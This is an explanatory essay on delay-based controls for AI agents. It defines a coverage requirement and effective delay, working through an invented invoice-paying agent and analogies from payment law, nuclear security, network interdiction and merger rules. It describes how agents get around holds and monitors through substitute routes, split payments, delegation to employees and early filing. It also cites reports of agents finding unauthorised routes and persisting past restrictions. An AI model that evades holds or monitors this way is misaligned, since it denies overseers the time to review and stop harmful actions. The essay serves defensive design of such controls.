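# When a delay constrains an agent: substitute routes and the coverage requirement

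## What a delay is for, and how an agent can go around it

A delay-based constraint is a rule that lets an action take effect only after a set time, so that people can review it and stop it if necessary. Banks hold suspicious payments under rules of this kind. Companies now hand purchasing, payments and programming to AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. Some researchers want similar rules for these agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, proposes "clearance periods", a cooling-off time before a deal between two organisations' agents becomes final. For markets where many agents trade at once, it also proposes compulsory delays between an agent's decision and its effect on the market.

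A delay of this sort usually slows one way of doing something. If the agent can get the same result sooner another way, the people relying on the delay do not get the time they were counting on, however long the delay is. This is easy to miss because a 24-hour hold appears to give them 24 hours.

### Delaying and forbidding

Delaying an action, unlike forbidding it, postpones the decision about whether to allow it. The agent may still act, and the action will go through unless a person intervenes before the time is up. A delay therefore suits actions that are harmless in most instances, such as purchases by a company's purchasing agent, which the company can hardly forbid. Reid and colleagues imagine such an agent that may spend up to 20,000 dollars on server hardware. Partway through a negotiation lasting several days, its owner realises that the limit should have been 10,000 dollars and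 lowers it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A cooling-off period would give the owner a chance to undo the purchase without banning purchases.

A delay helps only if people use the time. If nobody looks at the purchase during the cooling-off period, an order for the wrong servers will still go through a few days later.

British payment law treats delaying a payment and refusing it as separate powers. Since October 2024, a payment provider may hold a customer's payment if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that somebody else has tricked the customer into making it. Under the *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority, the country's financial regulator, the provider may use the hold only to contact the payer, or others such as the police or the receiving provider,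 and find out whether to execute the payment. The hold can last until the end of the fourth business day after the order came in, but a provider that satisfies itself earlier must pay at once. The provider also owes the customer any interest or charges that the hold directly causes. Refusal has its own conditions, which the decision to delay does not alter.

Designers of security for nuclear sites apply the same idea to physical barriers. The technical guidance on physical protection from the IAEA (the International Atomic Energy Agency) says that "All barriers can eventually be defeated", and that a barrier's purpose is to let guards respond before the intruder has finished. The agency concludes that only delay after the first detection helps the response, which is also true in software. If a fence holds an intruder for ten minutes before any sensor detects him, the guards gain no time to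 respond. ORNL's *Module 5*, a set of training slides from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, classes delay before detection as deterrence and counts an alarm as detection only once somebody has assessed it. Similarly, holding an agent's payment overnight in a queue nobody watches does not help anyone respond to it.

### How long people need

The response time, W, is the time people need after an alert to judge what is happening and stop it. It includes finding the right person, working out whether the alarm is real, and halting the action.

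A few timing figures for AI agents are public. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, divides the interval between an agent's action and its remedy into three lags: from the action to a flag raised by an automated monitor, from the flag to the start of human review, and from review to the fix. W covers everything after the flag. The study illustrates the lags with an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an agent found an unauthorised way to reach an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but the run went on for another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it, so most of the total time came after the flag.

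W also varies a great deal. Pistillo and colleagues describe one arrangement in which staff should either dismiss a flag quickly or pause the activity within 30 minutes, while Anthropic, another AI developer, reports that its human reviews almost always happen within a week. W also depends on workload. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and reviewers could handle about 50 a week, roughly the rate at Anthropic, the backlog would take about two years to clear. The Apollo researchers concede that staff could work faster in an emergency, though it is unclear whether they could speed up enough. A delay that is normally long enough may therefore be too short when it is most needed, so anyone who sets one ought to know which value of W it assumes.

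### Agents, channels and routes

The agents in this report combine a large language model (a program that takes instructions in ordinary language) with software that lets the model act. Reid and colleagues describe a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts, observes the result and starts again. The model acts through tools, which *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes as software that allows an agent to carry out actions and change its environment. A tool may query a database, run code, send an email or submit a payment.

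The agent's loop matters more for delays than any single tool does. A conventional payment script that meets a hold will wait or fail with an error. An agent receives the hold as another observation and uses it to plan its next step, which nobody has specified in advance. According to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), the language model chooses the actions, their order and their number while it works, so two runs of the same agent on the same task may take different paths.

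A channel is one means of acting that people can gate separately, such as a payment tool, a trading venue or a file-editing command. A route is a complete sequence of actions, through one or more channels, that ends in a given outcome. The outcome is the change in the world that the constraint is meant to hold back, described without reference to how it happens. A substitute route is another route to the same outcome that the agent can take when the first is delayed.

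People attach delays to channels, such as a payment tool, because a channel has an owner and a settings page, while an outcome such as losing money does not. But a delay on a channel holds up every harmless action along with the rare harmful one, and agents already wait a lot. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that sessions with its model Claude are idle around 80% of the time, pending human input. A company in that position has good reason to delay only the channel that looks most dangerous.

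This problem predates AI. When the FCA consulted on its guidance, some respondents said that a customer who trusts a fraudster may react to one provider's refusal by paying through another, and still lose the money. They wanted providers to be able to use the hold to talk the customer out of paying. The FCA confirmed that nothing in the relevant regulation stops a provider from trying to deter the payer from using other means. Refusing a payment therefore has the same gap as delaying it when the refusal applies to only one channel. The respondents' remedy was to change the payer's mind, because the payer was the only thing common to all the routes.

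Agents have begun to cause similar problems. Pistillo and colleagues note that monitors that block actions generally block them one at a time, while agents keep looking for workarounds at machine speed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, whereas a newer one built for long tasks often kept trying. These are developers' and auditors' observations about particular systems, and they do not establish how often agents work around a mere delay, but they make it unsafe to assume that an agent will wait.

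### An agent that pays invoices

Take an invented company whose AI agent pays its invoices. The figures are invented as well. The agent can read the accounts, submit payments and write to employees. The outcome of concern is 50,000 euros leaving the company for good, meaning that the money has gone and the company can no longer call it back. The agent has three routes to that outcome:

| Route | What the agent does | Time from the agent's first step until the money is gone |
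|---|---|---|
| A | Makes a direct bank transfer | 1 hour |
| B | Adds the invoice to the scheduled payment batch | 6 hours |
| C | Asks an employee to pay by hand | 30 hours |

Reviewers need 12 hours to respond, so W is 12 hours. In that time, someone in accounts has to notice the alert, call the supplier, compare bank details and find a manager authorized to freeze a payment. For simplicity, we assume the alert reaches them as soon as the agent takes its first step on any of the three routes.

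The company, worried about direct transfers, puts a 24-hour hold on them. Then an invoice for 50,000 euros arrives. It is forged but looks in order, and it includes a supplier penalty for late payment. The agent submits a transfer and learns that it will not go out until tomorrow. The next payment batch is this afternoon.

The agent doesn't need bad intentions to move the invoice into the batch. A conscientious clerk with the same instructions might well do the same and think it good service. In the server purchase that Reid and colleagues describe, the agent had already closed its deal and had no reason to look for another way to close it, so a cooling-off period alone could have caught the mistake. The invoice agent, by contrast, still has a task to finish, and the hold is keeping it from finishing. It need not recognise the hold as a safety measure, and may take it for an ordinary bank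 delay.

A delay on one channel gives people time to intervene only if the agent cannot reach the same outcome too soon by another route. The coverage requirement is therefore that every route, including those on which the company has placed no delay, must leave the reviewers the time they need. To tell whether the company meets this requirement, one needs to know the effective delay, which is how much later the money can first leave when all routes are counted, and not just the stated length of the hold.

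Nuclear security has much the same rule for buildings. One method in the IAEA's guidance rates a site by its most vulnerable path, and according to the Oak Ridge slides, a good barrier system should have "balanced design; no weak links". A heavier door doesn't help if the intruder can come through the window. The rule is easier to apply to a building than to an agent, because a building's doors and windows stay in place.

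Three questions must be answered before this rule can work as a safeguard. One is when two routes count as leading to the same outcome. Paying by transfer and paying by batch clearly do, for the company's purposes. The answer is less clear when an agent signs a contract obliging the company to pay 50,000 euros next month, because no money has left yet but the company may no longer be able to keep it. If the outcome is defined too narrowly, the rule will not count such routes, but a broad definition may bring much of the agent's routine work under the constraint.

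Second, a more capable agent may have more routes, or faster ones. The table above lists the routes somebody at the company thought of, with the times they expected. A more capable agent might find a fourth, or get an employee to pay in much less than 30 hours. Physical barriers have a similar problem. The IAEA points out that a wall that must hold for 30 minutes has to be more robust if the attackers may have explosives than if they have only hand tools. The delay a barrier provides therefore depends on who is trying to get past it, so the expected times may no longer hold after a company upgrades its agent.

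The remaining question is whether people can gate the outcome itself. Under action-level gating, the company reviews each proposed action or tool call, whereas under outcome-level gating it would decide by the effect, whichever action produces it. The FCA's guidance includes a limited example of something similar. The regulator thinks money on hold should stay in the payer's account, where it can keep earning interest, but the payer should not be able to spend it. During the hold, a second payment from the same account cannot use that money, whether the customer makes it by telephone, at a branch or through an app. The customer can still send savings from another bank as easily as before.

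## The coverage requirement stated exactly

The claim that a delay on one channel gains little while a fast substitute stays open rests on four premises about the agent:

1. The agent seeks the outcome, or has a task that brings the outcome about.
2. It knows which routes are open to it and how long each one takes, including any hold.
3. It has no preference between the routes apart from speed.
4. It takes the fastest.

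If all four premises are true, the outcome arrives as soon as the fastest route allows, counting the holds. The invoice agent satisfies the first premise because its task is to pay the forged invoice, and it satisfies the second once it has read the batch schedule and the notice of the hold.

Any of the premises may be false of a particular agent. An agent that does not know about the payment batch will wait for the transfer, and one that prefers transfers, perhaps because of its instructions, may wait as well. An agent that hands the invoice back to a person when it meets a hold may never cause the outcome at all. In these cases the money leaves later than the premises predict, or not at all, but never earlier. The fastest route therefore sets the earliest possible time for the outcome for any agent, and a company that wants to be sure how much time its reviewers will have can calculate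 with that figure alone.

A partial hold may still protect the company's money by luck. But if it works only because the agent has not noticed the batch, it could fail as soon as the agent looks at the accounts manual.

### The effective delay

Let t(r) be the base time of a route r: the time from the agent's first step to the outcome if nobody delays anything. Let d(r) be the delay that the constraint adds to that route. The outcome can then first occur at

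T = the minimum, over all routes r, of t(r) + d(r).

The effective delay is T minus the smallest base time, which is when the outcome could have occurred without the constraint.

Suppose the company delays only the fastest route, by d hours. The agent then uses either that route or the second-fastest, whichever is now quicker. The gain is therefore the smaller of d and the gap between the two routes' base times.

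In the invoice example, a bank transfer takes 1 hour and the batch takes 6, so the gap is 5 hours. A 24-hour hold on transfers gains 5 hours, as would a 5-hour hold or a month-long one.

| | No holds | 24-hour hold on A | 24-hour holds on A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A, bank transfer | hour 1 | hour 25 | hour 25 |
| Route B, payment batch | hour 6 | hour 6 | hour 30 |
| Route C, employee pays by hand | hour 30 | hour 30 | hour 30 |
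| Earliest payment | hour 1 | hour 6 | hour 25 |
| Effective delay | none | 5 hours | 24 hours |

With only the hold on A, the reviewers have until hour 6, which is half the 12 hours they need. A second hold, on the batch, moves the earliest payment to hour 25 and gives them more than enough time.

Route C has no hold in either case and does not need one, because an employee takes 30 hours to make the payment anyway. So it is too strong to say that every route must be delayed. As long as the alert goes out at the agent's first step, the coverage requirement is that t(r) + d(r) must be at least W on every route, and a slow route can meet it without a hold.

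By the same inequality, the shortest sufficient holds are 11 hours for transfers, 6 hours for the batch and none for manual payments. The company's 24-hour holds allow for slow reviewers, who would still be in time if they took 25 hours.

Holds on alternative routes also gain more time together than the sum of their separate gains. A hold on transfers alone gains 5 hours, and a hold on the batch alone gains nothing, because the agent makes a transfer instead. The two together gain 24 hours. Mathematicians call this property supermodularity, meaning that each hold adds at least as much time when others are already in place as it would without them. The reverse property, submodularity, appears when the company puts two successive holds on one route and leaves the others open. If transfers had two successive holds of 4 hours, the first would gain 4 hours and the second only 1, because by then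 the batch would be quicker.

Zhou, Jiang and Shen (2026), in *Supermodularity and Submodularity in Network Interdiction*, work out when each property applies in several kinds of network, mainly to speed up the search for the best places to obstruct. The distinction matters here because a company that tested its holds one at a time would find that the hold on the batch did nothing, and might remove it. But once transfers have a hold, the hold on the batch supplies 19 of the 24 hours.

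### When the alert comes late

So far the reviewers have learned of each payment at the agent's first step. In practice the alert may come at a different time on each route. Call that time s(r), counted from the first step. The reviewers then have only the hours between the alert and the outcome, and the full coverage requirement is

t(r) + d(r) − s(r) ≥ W, for every route r.

The company in the earlier example holds transfers and batches for 24 hours. Its payment system alerts the reviewers as soon as the agent submits a payment by either route, so s is zero for both. Route C begins with a message to an employee, and no monitor reads those messages. If the reviewers first learn of the payment at hour 20, when the employee enters it at the bank, they have 10 hours left. The route then fails the requirement, because the alert would have to reach them by hour 18.

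The company could fix this by adding a 2-hour delay to manual payments, or by having a monitor flag any message in which the agent asks somebody to pay. The monitor would not slow down harmless payments, but it would give the reviewers more flags to read, and a longer queue raises W for every route.

Engineers who protect nuclear sites draw the same calculation as a timeline. *Basics of Physical Protection Systems* (2010), a set of training slides from Sandia National Laboratories, a United States government laboratory, marks when the first alarm sounds, when somebody has assessed it and when guards interrupt the intruder. The slides compare these times with the time the intruder needs to finish, and show three ways for the guards to arrive too late. The barriers may hold the intruder too briefly (a small d in the formula), the first alarm may come late (a large s), or the guards may be slow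 (a large W).

The slides recommend placing detection toward the perimeter and delay near the target. For the invoice agent, that would mean an alert at the first trace of a payment and a hold just before the bank releases the money. If the transfer system instead alerted the reviewers only when the 24-hour hold ended, they would have just 1 of the payment's 25 hours to act.

Late alerts also mean that the fastest route may not be the most dangerous one. With holds on A and B, an agent in a hurry makes a bank transfer. The money would leave at hour 25, and the reviewers have plenty of time to stop it because they have known since the start. An agent that wanted to avoid the reviewers would ask the employee instead, since that leaves them only 10 hours. Sandia National Laboratories tells designers to expect this sort of behaviour from intruders, and assumes that they stay covert until somebody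 detects them. But an honest agent might also ask the employee, for instance because the invoice names her as the contact. A company that checked only the fastest route would miss the problem, so it has to check the requirement on each route separately.

### Balanced protection, and why an average can mislead

Security engineers call a site balanced when every path an intruder might take is about equally difficult. Analysts had long judged balance by eye. *Quantifying the Degree of Balance in Physical Protection Systems* (Wyss, 2009) proposed a way to measure it, using probabilities instead of hours. For each possible attack, the method multiplies the probability that the guards interrupt it in time, P_I, by the probability that they then defeat the attackers, P_N. The product, P_E, is the probability that the protection works against that attack.

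Both probabilities apply in the accounts department. The time that reviewers and banks take varies from day to day, so a route that leaves 13 hours will sometimes be too fast for the reviewers. Reviewers who arrive in time may also make the wrong decision, for example by ringing the telephone number on the forged invoice to check the bank details. If they reach the payment in time nine times out of ten, and recognise the forgery in eight out of ten of those cases, P_E is 0.72. The coverage requirement concerns only the first probability, so meeting it gives reviewers time to judge but doesn't ensure that they judge correctly.

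Wyss assumes that attackers are intelligent and know the protection system, so they will choose from the few attacks with the lowest P_E. He therefore considers it reasonable to rate a whole site by its lowest P_E, just as the IAEA method uses the most vulnerable path. The formula for T takes a minimum in the same way, but over times instead of probabilities.

To measure balance, he sorts the attacks from most to least attractive and takes a weighted average with exponentially shrinking weights. The kth attack has weight α(1 − α)^(k − 1), where the analyst chooses α between 0 and 1. The site is unbalanced if this average is much better than the figure for the weakest path.

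The shrinking weights limit the influence of attacks that no sensible intruder would attempt. An analyst with enough time can think of an almost endless number of these, and in a plain average each one would make the site look safer. Wyss warns in his slides that somebody could game the figure this way. He also suggests averaging the attacker's chance of success, 1 − P_E, instead of P_E. The hopeless attacks then have small values as well as small weights, so the result depends less on how many of them the analyst lists.

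Averages are still dangerous if people use them to decide whether a site is safe. According to Wyss, the United States Department of Energy rated sites by their average P_E over six attractive attacks. He concedes in a footnote that this average can hide one highly vulnerable path among better-protected ones, and an attacker looking for the best option may well find it. The department addressed this with separate administrative rules.

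This can easily happen in the invoice example. With a hold on transfers alone and an alert at the first step, the three routes leave the reviewers 25, 6 and 30 hours. The mean is just over 20 hours, well above the 12 they need. An exponentially weighted average, with α at one half and the weights scaled to add up to one, is almost 15 hours. Either average would pass the company's test, yet the agent would pay the invoice through the batch in 6 hours. Wyss avoids this mistake by comparing the weighted average with the weakest path, since a gap between 15 and 6 hours is a clear sign of imbalance.

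Balance is still a different property from coverage. If every route left the reviewers 6 hours, the company's protection would be balanced but would fail on every route. Holds of 11 hours on transfers and 6 on the batch would leave the reviewers 12, 12 and 30 hours, which is enough even though the routes differ. Checking balance is mainly useful for finding where another hour of delay would be wasted.

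### Steps that several routes share

The company can cover both fast channels with a single hold if they share a step. Suppose the forged invoice names a new bank account, and the agent has to register that account before it can pay by transfer or by batch. An 11-hour hold on registering new accounts would leave the reviewers 12 hours on the transfer route and 17 on the batch route, while payments to familiar suppliers would go through at once. This would delay legitimate payments much less than two 24-hour holds on all payments. It works only if both routes require the registration step, and it would fail if the agent could overwrite an existing supplier's details without registering anything.

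In graph theory, a cut set is a set of steps that includes at least one from every route, so removing them all leaves no route. The company needs less than this because it can leave slow routes alone. Computer scientists call this weaker task the length-bounded cut problem, which *On Algorithms for L-bounded Cut Problem* (2017) defines as finding the smallest set of links whose removal leaves every remaining path longer than a given length L.

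For this purpose, a long enough hold on a step has the same effect as removing it. If the reviewers receive the alert before the hold begins, and the hold lasts at least W, every route through that step leaves them enough time. Only routes that avoid the step can still leave them too little.

Leaving the slow routes alone can reduce the number of links that must be removed. In *A Refined Complexity Analysis of Finding the Most Vital Edges*, Bazgan, Nichterlein and Niedermeier draw a small network with five paths of three links each between a start and an end. Removing two well-chosen links lengthens the shortest path to five links, while cutting the start off from the end takes three removals.

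### Alternatives and required tasks

A delay on one channel looks stronger than it is because most people's experience of delays comes from projects. The tasks in a project are usually all required, so one late task can hold up everything, as when a house has to wait for its roof even though the windows arrived on time. An agent's routes are alternatives, so a delay on one need not hold up the agent.

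If several tasks run side by side and all of them must finish, the outcome occurs when the last one does, at the maximum of t + d, rather than the minimum as with substitute routes. Suppose the company's payment could go out only after three simultaneous checks, taking 1, 6 and 30 hours. It would go out at hour 30. A 24-hour delay on the longest check would move the payment to hour 54. The same delay on the one-hour check would not postpone the payment, since that check would finish at hour 25, before the longest one.

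Project planners call a task critical if any delay to it delays the whole project, however many other tasks there are. When there are alternative routes, the company has to deal with every route that is too fast. It can instead make one step compulsory on all the routes, such as a manager's approval for any new account, so that a delay on that step delays every route.

Many projects combine the two patterns. A contractor may need both a permit and a crane, but have a choice of three crane-hire firms. A delay at one of those firms has little effect, but a delay at the permit office may stop the work.

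### Finding the best places for delays

Operations researchers have studied the placement of delays as "interdiction", often for military uses. *Shortest‐Path Network Interdiction* (Israeli and Wood, 2002) models a traveller who wants to take the shortest path through a network from a starting point to a destination, and an interdictor who has a limited budget for attacking links. Each attack either destroys a link or makes it longer. The interdictor chooses the attacks that make the traveller's shortest remaining path as long as possible.

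If the links are steps in a payment, the traveller is the agent and the interdictor is the company. The budget is how much inconvenience the company can tolerate, since each hold also slows down honest payments. The traveller knows about the attacks and takes the best remaining path. These assumptions amount to the same four premises about the agent.

Israeli and Wood wrote the whole contest as a single optimisation problem and then developed two methods that, in their tests, solved it orders of magnitude faster than a general solver applied directly. One method treats part of the task as a set-covering problem, which means finding a set of items that uses few resources and covers everything on a list. Here the items are links, and every path on a list of short paths must contain at least one chosen link.

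*On the Complexity of Delaying an Adversary's Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2005) studies the interdiction problem for projects. In its example, a country wants to complete a nuclear weapons programme as soon as possible, and an opponent can delay some of the tasks, for example by embargoing key materials. All the tasks are required, so the completion time is the length of the longest chain of tasks that must follow one another. After the opponent delays some tasks, the project manager sees which ones were delayed and reschedules the work to finish as early as possible.

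How hard it is to find the best plan depends on how the manager can respond. If the manager has only one way to carry out the project and cannot speed up any task, and every delay costs the opponent the same, a computer can find the best plan in polynomial time. This means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the project's size, which usually keeps it manageable. If the delays have different costs, the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a polynomial-time method. This version is only weakly NP-hard, because a simple method still works well unless the budget is a very large number.

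Once the manager can pay to speed tasks up, the problem is hard even when all the numbers are small. The project's delay can then differ from the delay the opponent adds, because the manager can make up some of the time. An invoice agent that could mark a batch as urgent could do the same, so the company would have to use the time an urgent batch takes for t(r), not the usual time.

Alternative technologies make the problem harder still. An earlier model from largely the same researchers used them to represent different means of enriching uranium, and they correspond to substitute routes here. Brown and colleagues prove that when a project combines required tasks with choices between technologies, it can be hard even to work out how soon the manager could finish under one given set of delays. A computer can quickly find the fastest route and compare its duration with W if each route is a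 plain sequence of steps, but when the outcome needs many tasks together, with alternatives for several of them, even checking whether a proposed set of holds achieves coverage may be difficult.

The paper adds that the situation is often better in practice, because a real project may have only two or three technologies to choose from. It suggests solving the simpler problem once for each technology and choosing the best of the resulting plans. Taken literally, this can fail in the same way as a hold on a single channel. The best plan against bank transfers puts a hold on transfers, and the best plan against the batch puts a hold on the batch. If the company can place two holds, it should use both, but neither plan necessarily includes both. A short list of alternatives does make it easy to check any proposed plan by calculating the finishing time under each alternative and taking the smallest.

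### How much the difficulty matters

Cutting every route in a network with as few removals as possible is easy for a computer, but cutting only the short routes is harder. *Length-Bounded Cuts* (2019) cites a proof that the problem is NP-hard even when the paths to be cut have at most four links. For networks in which links run both ways, Bazgan and colleagues identify where the problem becomes hard. Lengthening the shortest path by one unit takes polynomial time, because one can collect all the paths that are currently shortest and find the smallest cut that blocks them all, but lengthening it by two units is NP-hard.

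*Improved Hardness for Cut, Interdiction, and Firefighter Problems* (Lee, 2016) shows that it is also NP-hard to find an approximate answer, one that uses at most a fixed multiple of the smallest possible number of removals, whatever the multiple. This holds even if the answer may fall short of the required path length by a fixed factor. The proof assumes the Unique Games Conjecture, an unproven statement on which many results of this kind depend.

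These results concern worst-case networks and the problem of finding the smallest set of delays. A company can still achieve coverage if it is willing to inconvenience its staff. It can compute an ordinary cut and put a hold of at least W on every step in it. Every route will then leave enough time, provided the alerts come before the holds. In the five-path network, this method uses three removals where two would have been enough. In other networks the excess can be much larger, and the extra holds delay harmless work.

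Being able to choose the length of each hold also makes the problem easier. Bazgan and colleagues cite an older result by Fulkerson and Harding, which implies that the problem can be solved in polynomial time by lengthening links bit by bit instead of deleting them. So a company that can choose 11 hours for one channel and 6 for another, and counts the cost by the hour, has an easier problem than one that can only switch a standard 24-hour hold on or off.

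With three routes and a standard hold, there are only eight combinations, which the accounts department could compare on paper. Comparing them for an agent with hundreds of tools would require the algorithms, which all need a complete map of the steps and their times. A company may have such a map for its own payment channels, but not for an agent that plans its steps as it goes.

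## When two routes lead to the same outcome

Even with a complete map of the agent's steps, the company would still have to decide which routes lead to the same outcome. The agent may also be working toward a different outcome from the one the company has in mind.

### What the agent seeks and what the company fears

The invoice agent's task is to settle the invoice. The company fears paying out 50,000 euros that it can't get back. These are separate outcomes, but they are easy to confuse because a bank transfer causes both.

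Suppose, though, that the supplier named on the forged invoice owes the company 50,000 euros for returned goods. When the agent learns that its transfer will wait until tomorrow, it could add the invoice to the batch. It could also ask an employee to set the invoice off against the supplier's debt, so that the company pays nothing. The books would then be wrong, because the real supplier never sent the invoice, but the company could correct them once it discovered the forgery.

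If the agent chooses the set-off, the hold has succeeded, because the money is still in the account even though the agent found a way around the hold within hours. Anyone who only counted how often agents get around holds would record this as a failure.

The two outcomes can also come apart the other way:

| What the agent does | Is the invoice settled? | Is the money gone? |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the invoice to the payment batch | Yes | Yes |
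| Has the invoice set off against the supplier's debt | Yes | No |
| Replaces the supplier's bank details with the forger's | No | Yes, at the next payment to that supplier |
| Asks an employee to query the invoice | No | No |

A delayed agent looks for other ways to pay the invoice, but the company should judge its hold by whether money is lost. Changing the bank details doesn't pay the invoice, and an agent might do it just to keep the records up to date. The company still has to count the change as a route to losing money, because the next genuine payment would go to the forger.

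The chance of a set-off does not satisfy the coverage requirement, because the batch is still open. But the company can make a delayed agent more likely to do something harmless. For instance, it could let the agent mark an invoice as disputed and treat that as finishing the task.

### Effect equivalence

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, offer a definition of when two actions come to the same thing. The two are founders of a security company, ZAST.AI, and their paper describes a system that checks an agent's actions just before they take effect. They call two actions a and a′ effect-equivalent when their effects are the same:

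a ≡ₑ a′ if and only if Effects(a) = Effects(a′).

Zheng and Yang use data leaks as an example. An agent can send the same confidential file out by email, through a web browser, with a typed command or through another agent, so guarding only the email tool does not protect the file. They conclude that the checks "must cover the effect class, not only one tool name". An effect class is a group of actions that produce the same kind of effect through different tools.

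Conversely, the same tool can have different effects. In another of their examples, a company approves a payment to a merchant it has listed under a short alias. A faulty component then looks up the alias and fills in an attacker's bank account. A check on tool names lets the payment through because the tool is still the payment tool, even though the money goes to the attacker instead of the merchant.

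In Zheng and Yang's system, an action takes effect only at a checkpoint that requires a valid permit. They prove that if an agent can reach a protected effect by even one path that avoids the checkpoint, the guarantee fails for the whole class, however good the checks are elsewhere, because an attacker will take that path. This is stricter than the coverage requirement, which lets the company leave a slow route such as manual payment without a hold.

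Zheng and Yang tested the system on 2,560 simulated attacks, covering 32 kinds of fault in four settings such as payments and email. A control that checked only the tool's name let every attack succeed, while the full system stopped them all. When they allowed actions to bypass the checkpoint, attacks succeeded again in 24 of the 128 combinations of fault and setting. The tests used no language model, and Zheng and Yang designed the faults themselves. The results confirm that the software enforces its rules, but they don't measure how often it would stop real attacks.

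The system also relies on people to list the equivalent actions. Zheng and Yang acknowledge that it does not find every path to an effect by itself, and they advise reviewers to test which effects an agent can reach instead of only checking the list of tools.

Making that list takes judgement, because the definition is too strict if taken literally. A bank transfer and a batch payment never have exactly the same effects, since they go out at different times and leave different records. They are equivalent only in the respects that matter to the company, such as how much money leaves, who receives it and whether the company can get it back. The company has to choose these respects before it can sort actions into classes.

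### A legal delay defined by substance

The US Congress had to make this choice when it wrote the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (HSR), which requires companies planning a large acquisition to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, and then wait before completing it. Davis Polk's *FTC secures record-breaking fines for failure to file HSR* (2026) gives the current threshold as 133.9 million dollars and the usual wait as 30 days. The agencies use the time to investigate whether the deal would harm competition and, if necessary, to ask a court to block it.

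An acquirer still has to wait if its shares are registered in someone else's name. The FTC's rules define holding shares as beneficial ownership, whether direct or through agents, controlled companies or other means. If a stockbroker keeps shares in its own name for a client, the client is the holder. A buyer can also break the law by taking control of the target too early. Mondaq's *The toll of non-compliance* describes a case against three oil companies in which the agencies alleged that the buyer and its sister company had taken over decisions at the target before the deal closed. The purchase agreement gave them approval rights over some of the target's activities.

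A separate rule, section 801.90 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), requires the agencies to disregard any transaction or device that companies use for the purpose of avoiding the act's requirements, and to apply the act to "the substance of the transaction".

Canon's purchase of a medical subsidiary from Toshiba shows how the rule works. According to the FTC, a specially created company bought all the subsidiary's voting shares for $900, while Canon paid roughly $6 billion for a single non-voting share and options to take over the rest. Formally, neither purchase required a filing. But the sale had passed its commit point before the review began. Toshiba had already received the full price and given up its interest, so the agencies would have had no effective way to stop the deal if they had later found it illegal. Canon and Toshiba each paid $2.5 million to settle the case.

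The FTC says that a respectable motive is no defence. Toshiba needed the money quickly to avoid bankruptcy, but it got the money quickly only because the filing came late. The test is whether the companies chose the deal's structure for a benefit that comes from avoiding or delaying the filing. If they chose it for an unrelated tax benefit and it also delays the filing, the rule does not apply. By the same test, the invoice agent would be avoiding the hold if it used the batch to escape a late-payment penalty, even if it did not mean to deceive anyone.

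The largest penalty so far for failing to file came in July 2026. The Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that Edwards Lifesciences, a medical device maker, wanted to buy JC Medical from its owner, Genesis MedTech, without a review. The threshold for review was then $119.5 million, and Genesis thought JC Medical was worth at least $125 million. Edwards paid $115 million, plus possible later payments, and invested $25 million in Genesis. Counting just $5 million of that investment as part of the price would put the deal over the threshold. Edwards told another company that the deal was "below the threshold! Intentional".

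That other company was JenaValve, JC Medical's only competitor, and Edwards agreed to buy it the day after completing the first purchase. The FTC obtained a court order blocking the second deal in January 2026. In the settlement over the first purchase, Edwards agreed to pay $10 million and Genesis $2 million. Both deny wrongdoing.

As a delay, the rule is weak because the agencies applied it two years after the purchase. Cooley's *FTC Secures Record $12 Million Penalty for HSR Violation* (2026) suggests that the case grew out of the investigation into JenaValve, so the agencies might have missed the violation if Edwards had stopped at one acquisition. A fine may still deter other companies, but for the invoice agent, a judgement about substance has to come before the payment goes out.

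The company can also stop asking why an agent chose its route. An agent that always pays a certain supplier through the batch isn't avoiding anything, but when it pays the forged invoice that way, the reviewers still have only 6 hours.

### Splitting, delegation and early filing

An agent could replace one payment of 50,000 euros with five of 10,000. None of the five has the same effect as the original payment, so a definition that compares one action with another will miss the substitution. The definition has to compare the effect of the original action with the combined effect of a sequence of actions.

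In a similar example from the merger rules, the owner of twenty hardware stores sells them to one buyer through five contracts of $12 million each, completed on five successive days. Each contract falls below the filing threshold. Because the sale appears to have been split to avoid filing, the Code of Federal Regulations treats the five contracts as one transaction, and the parties have to file and wait.

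The company could follow this approach by holding any payment that brings the month's total to one payee above 10,000 euros. Up to 10,000 euros may still go out, but the rest will be held. The company has to check the total before each payment goes out, since an alert after the fifth payment would come too late. It also has to identify when several payees are really the same one. The rule will sometimes delay payment to a supplier who has simply sent several legitimate invoices.

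Delegation is harder to recognise because the agent's own action may look trivial. When the agent asks an employee to pay by hand, all it does directly is send a message, so the company has to count what the employee is likely to do in response. The merger rules treat ownership similarly. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acquiring and acquired persons* (2010), anyone who will hold shares through agents or others acting on their behalf counts as an acquirer.

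The same approach works for other software whose authority the company controls. Zheng and Yang's design stops an agent from gaining authority by passing a task along, because only a separately verified grant can add authority. But an employee already has authority to make payments, so an agent that can persuade her to use it doesn't need to obtain it. A hold at the bank that applies no matter who submits the payment would cover both cases.

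An agent can also start the delay early. Suppose it submits a transfer of 50,000 euros to a genuine supplier, and the reviewers find nothing wrong. After 23 hours it changes the bank account to the one on the forged invoice. If the change doesn't restart the delay, the money leaves at hour 25. The transfer has waited a full day, but the reviewers have had only 2 hours to examine the payment the bank makes.

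The agent might cause much the same problem by being too helpful. To avoid late-payment penalties, it could file transfers for invoices it expects but has not received. The reviewers would have no invoice to check, and by the time a forged one arrived, the hold on a matching transfer might already have expired.

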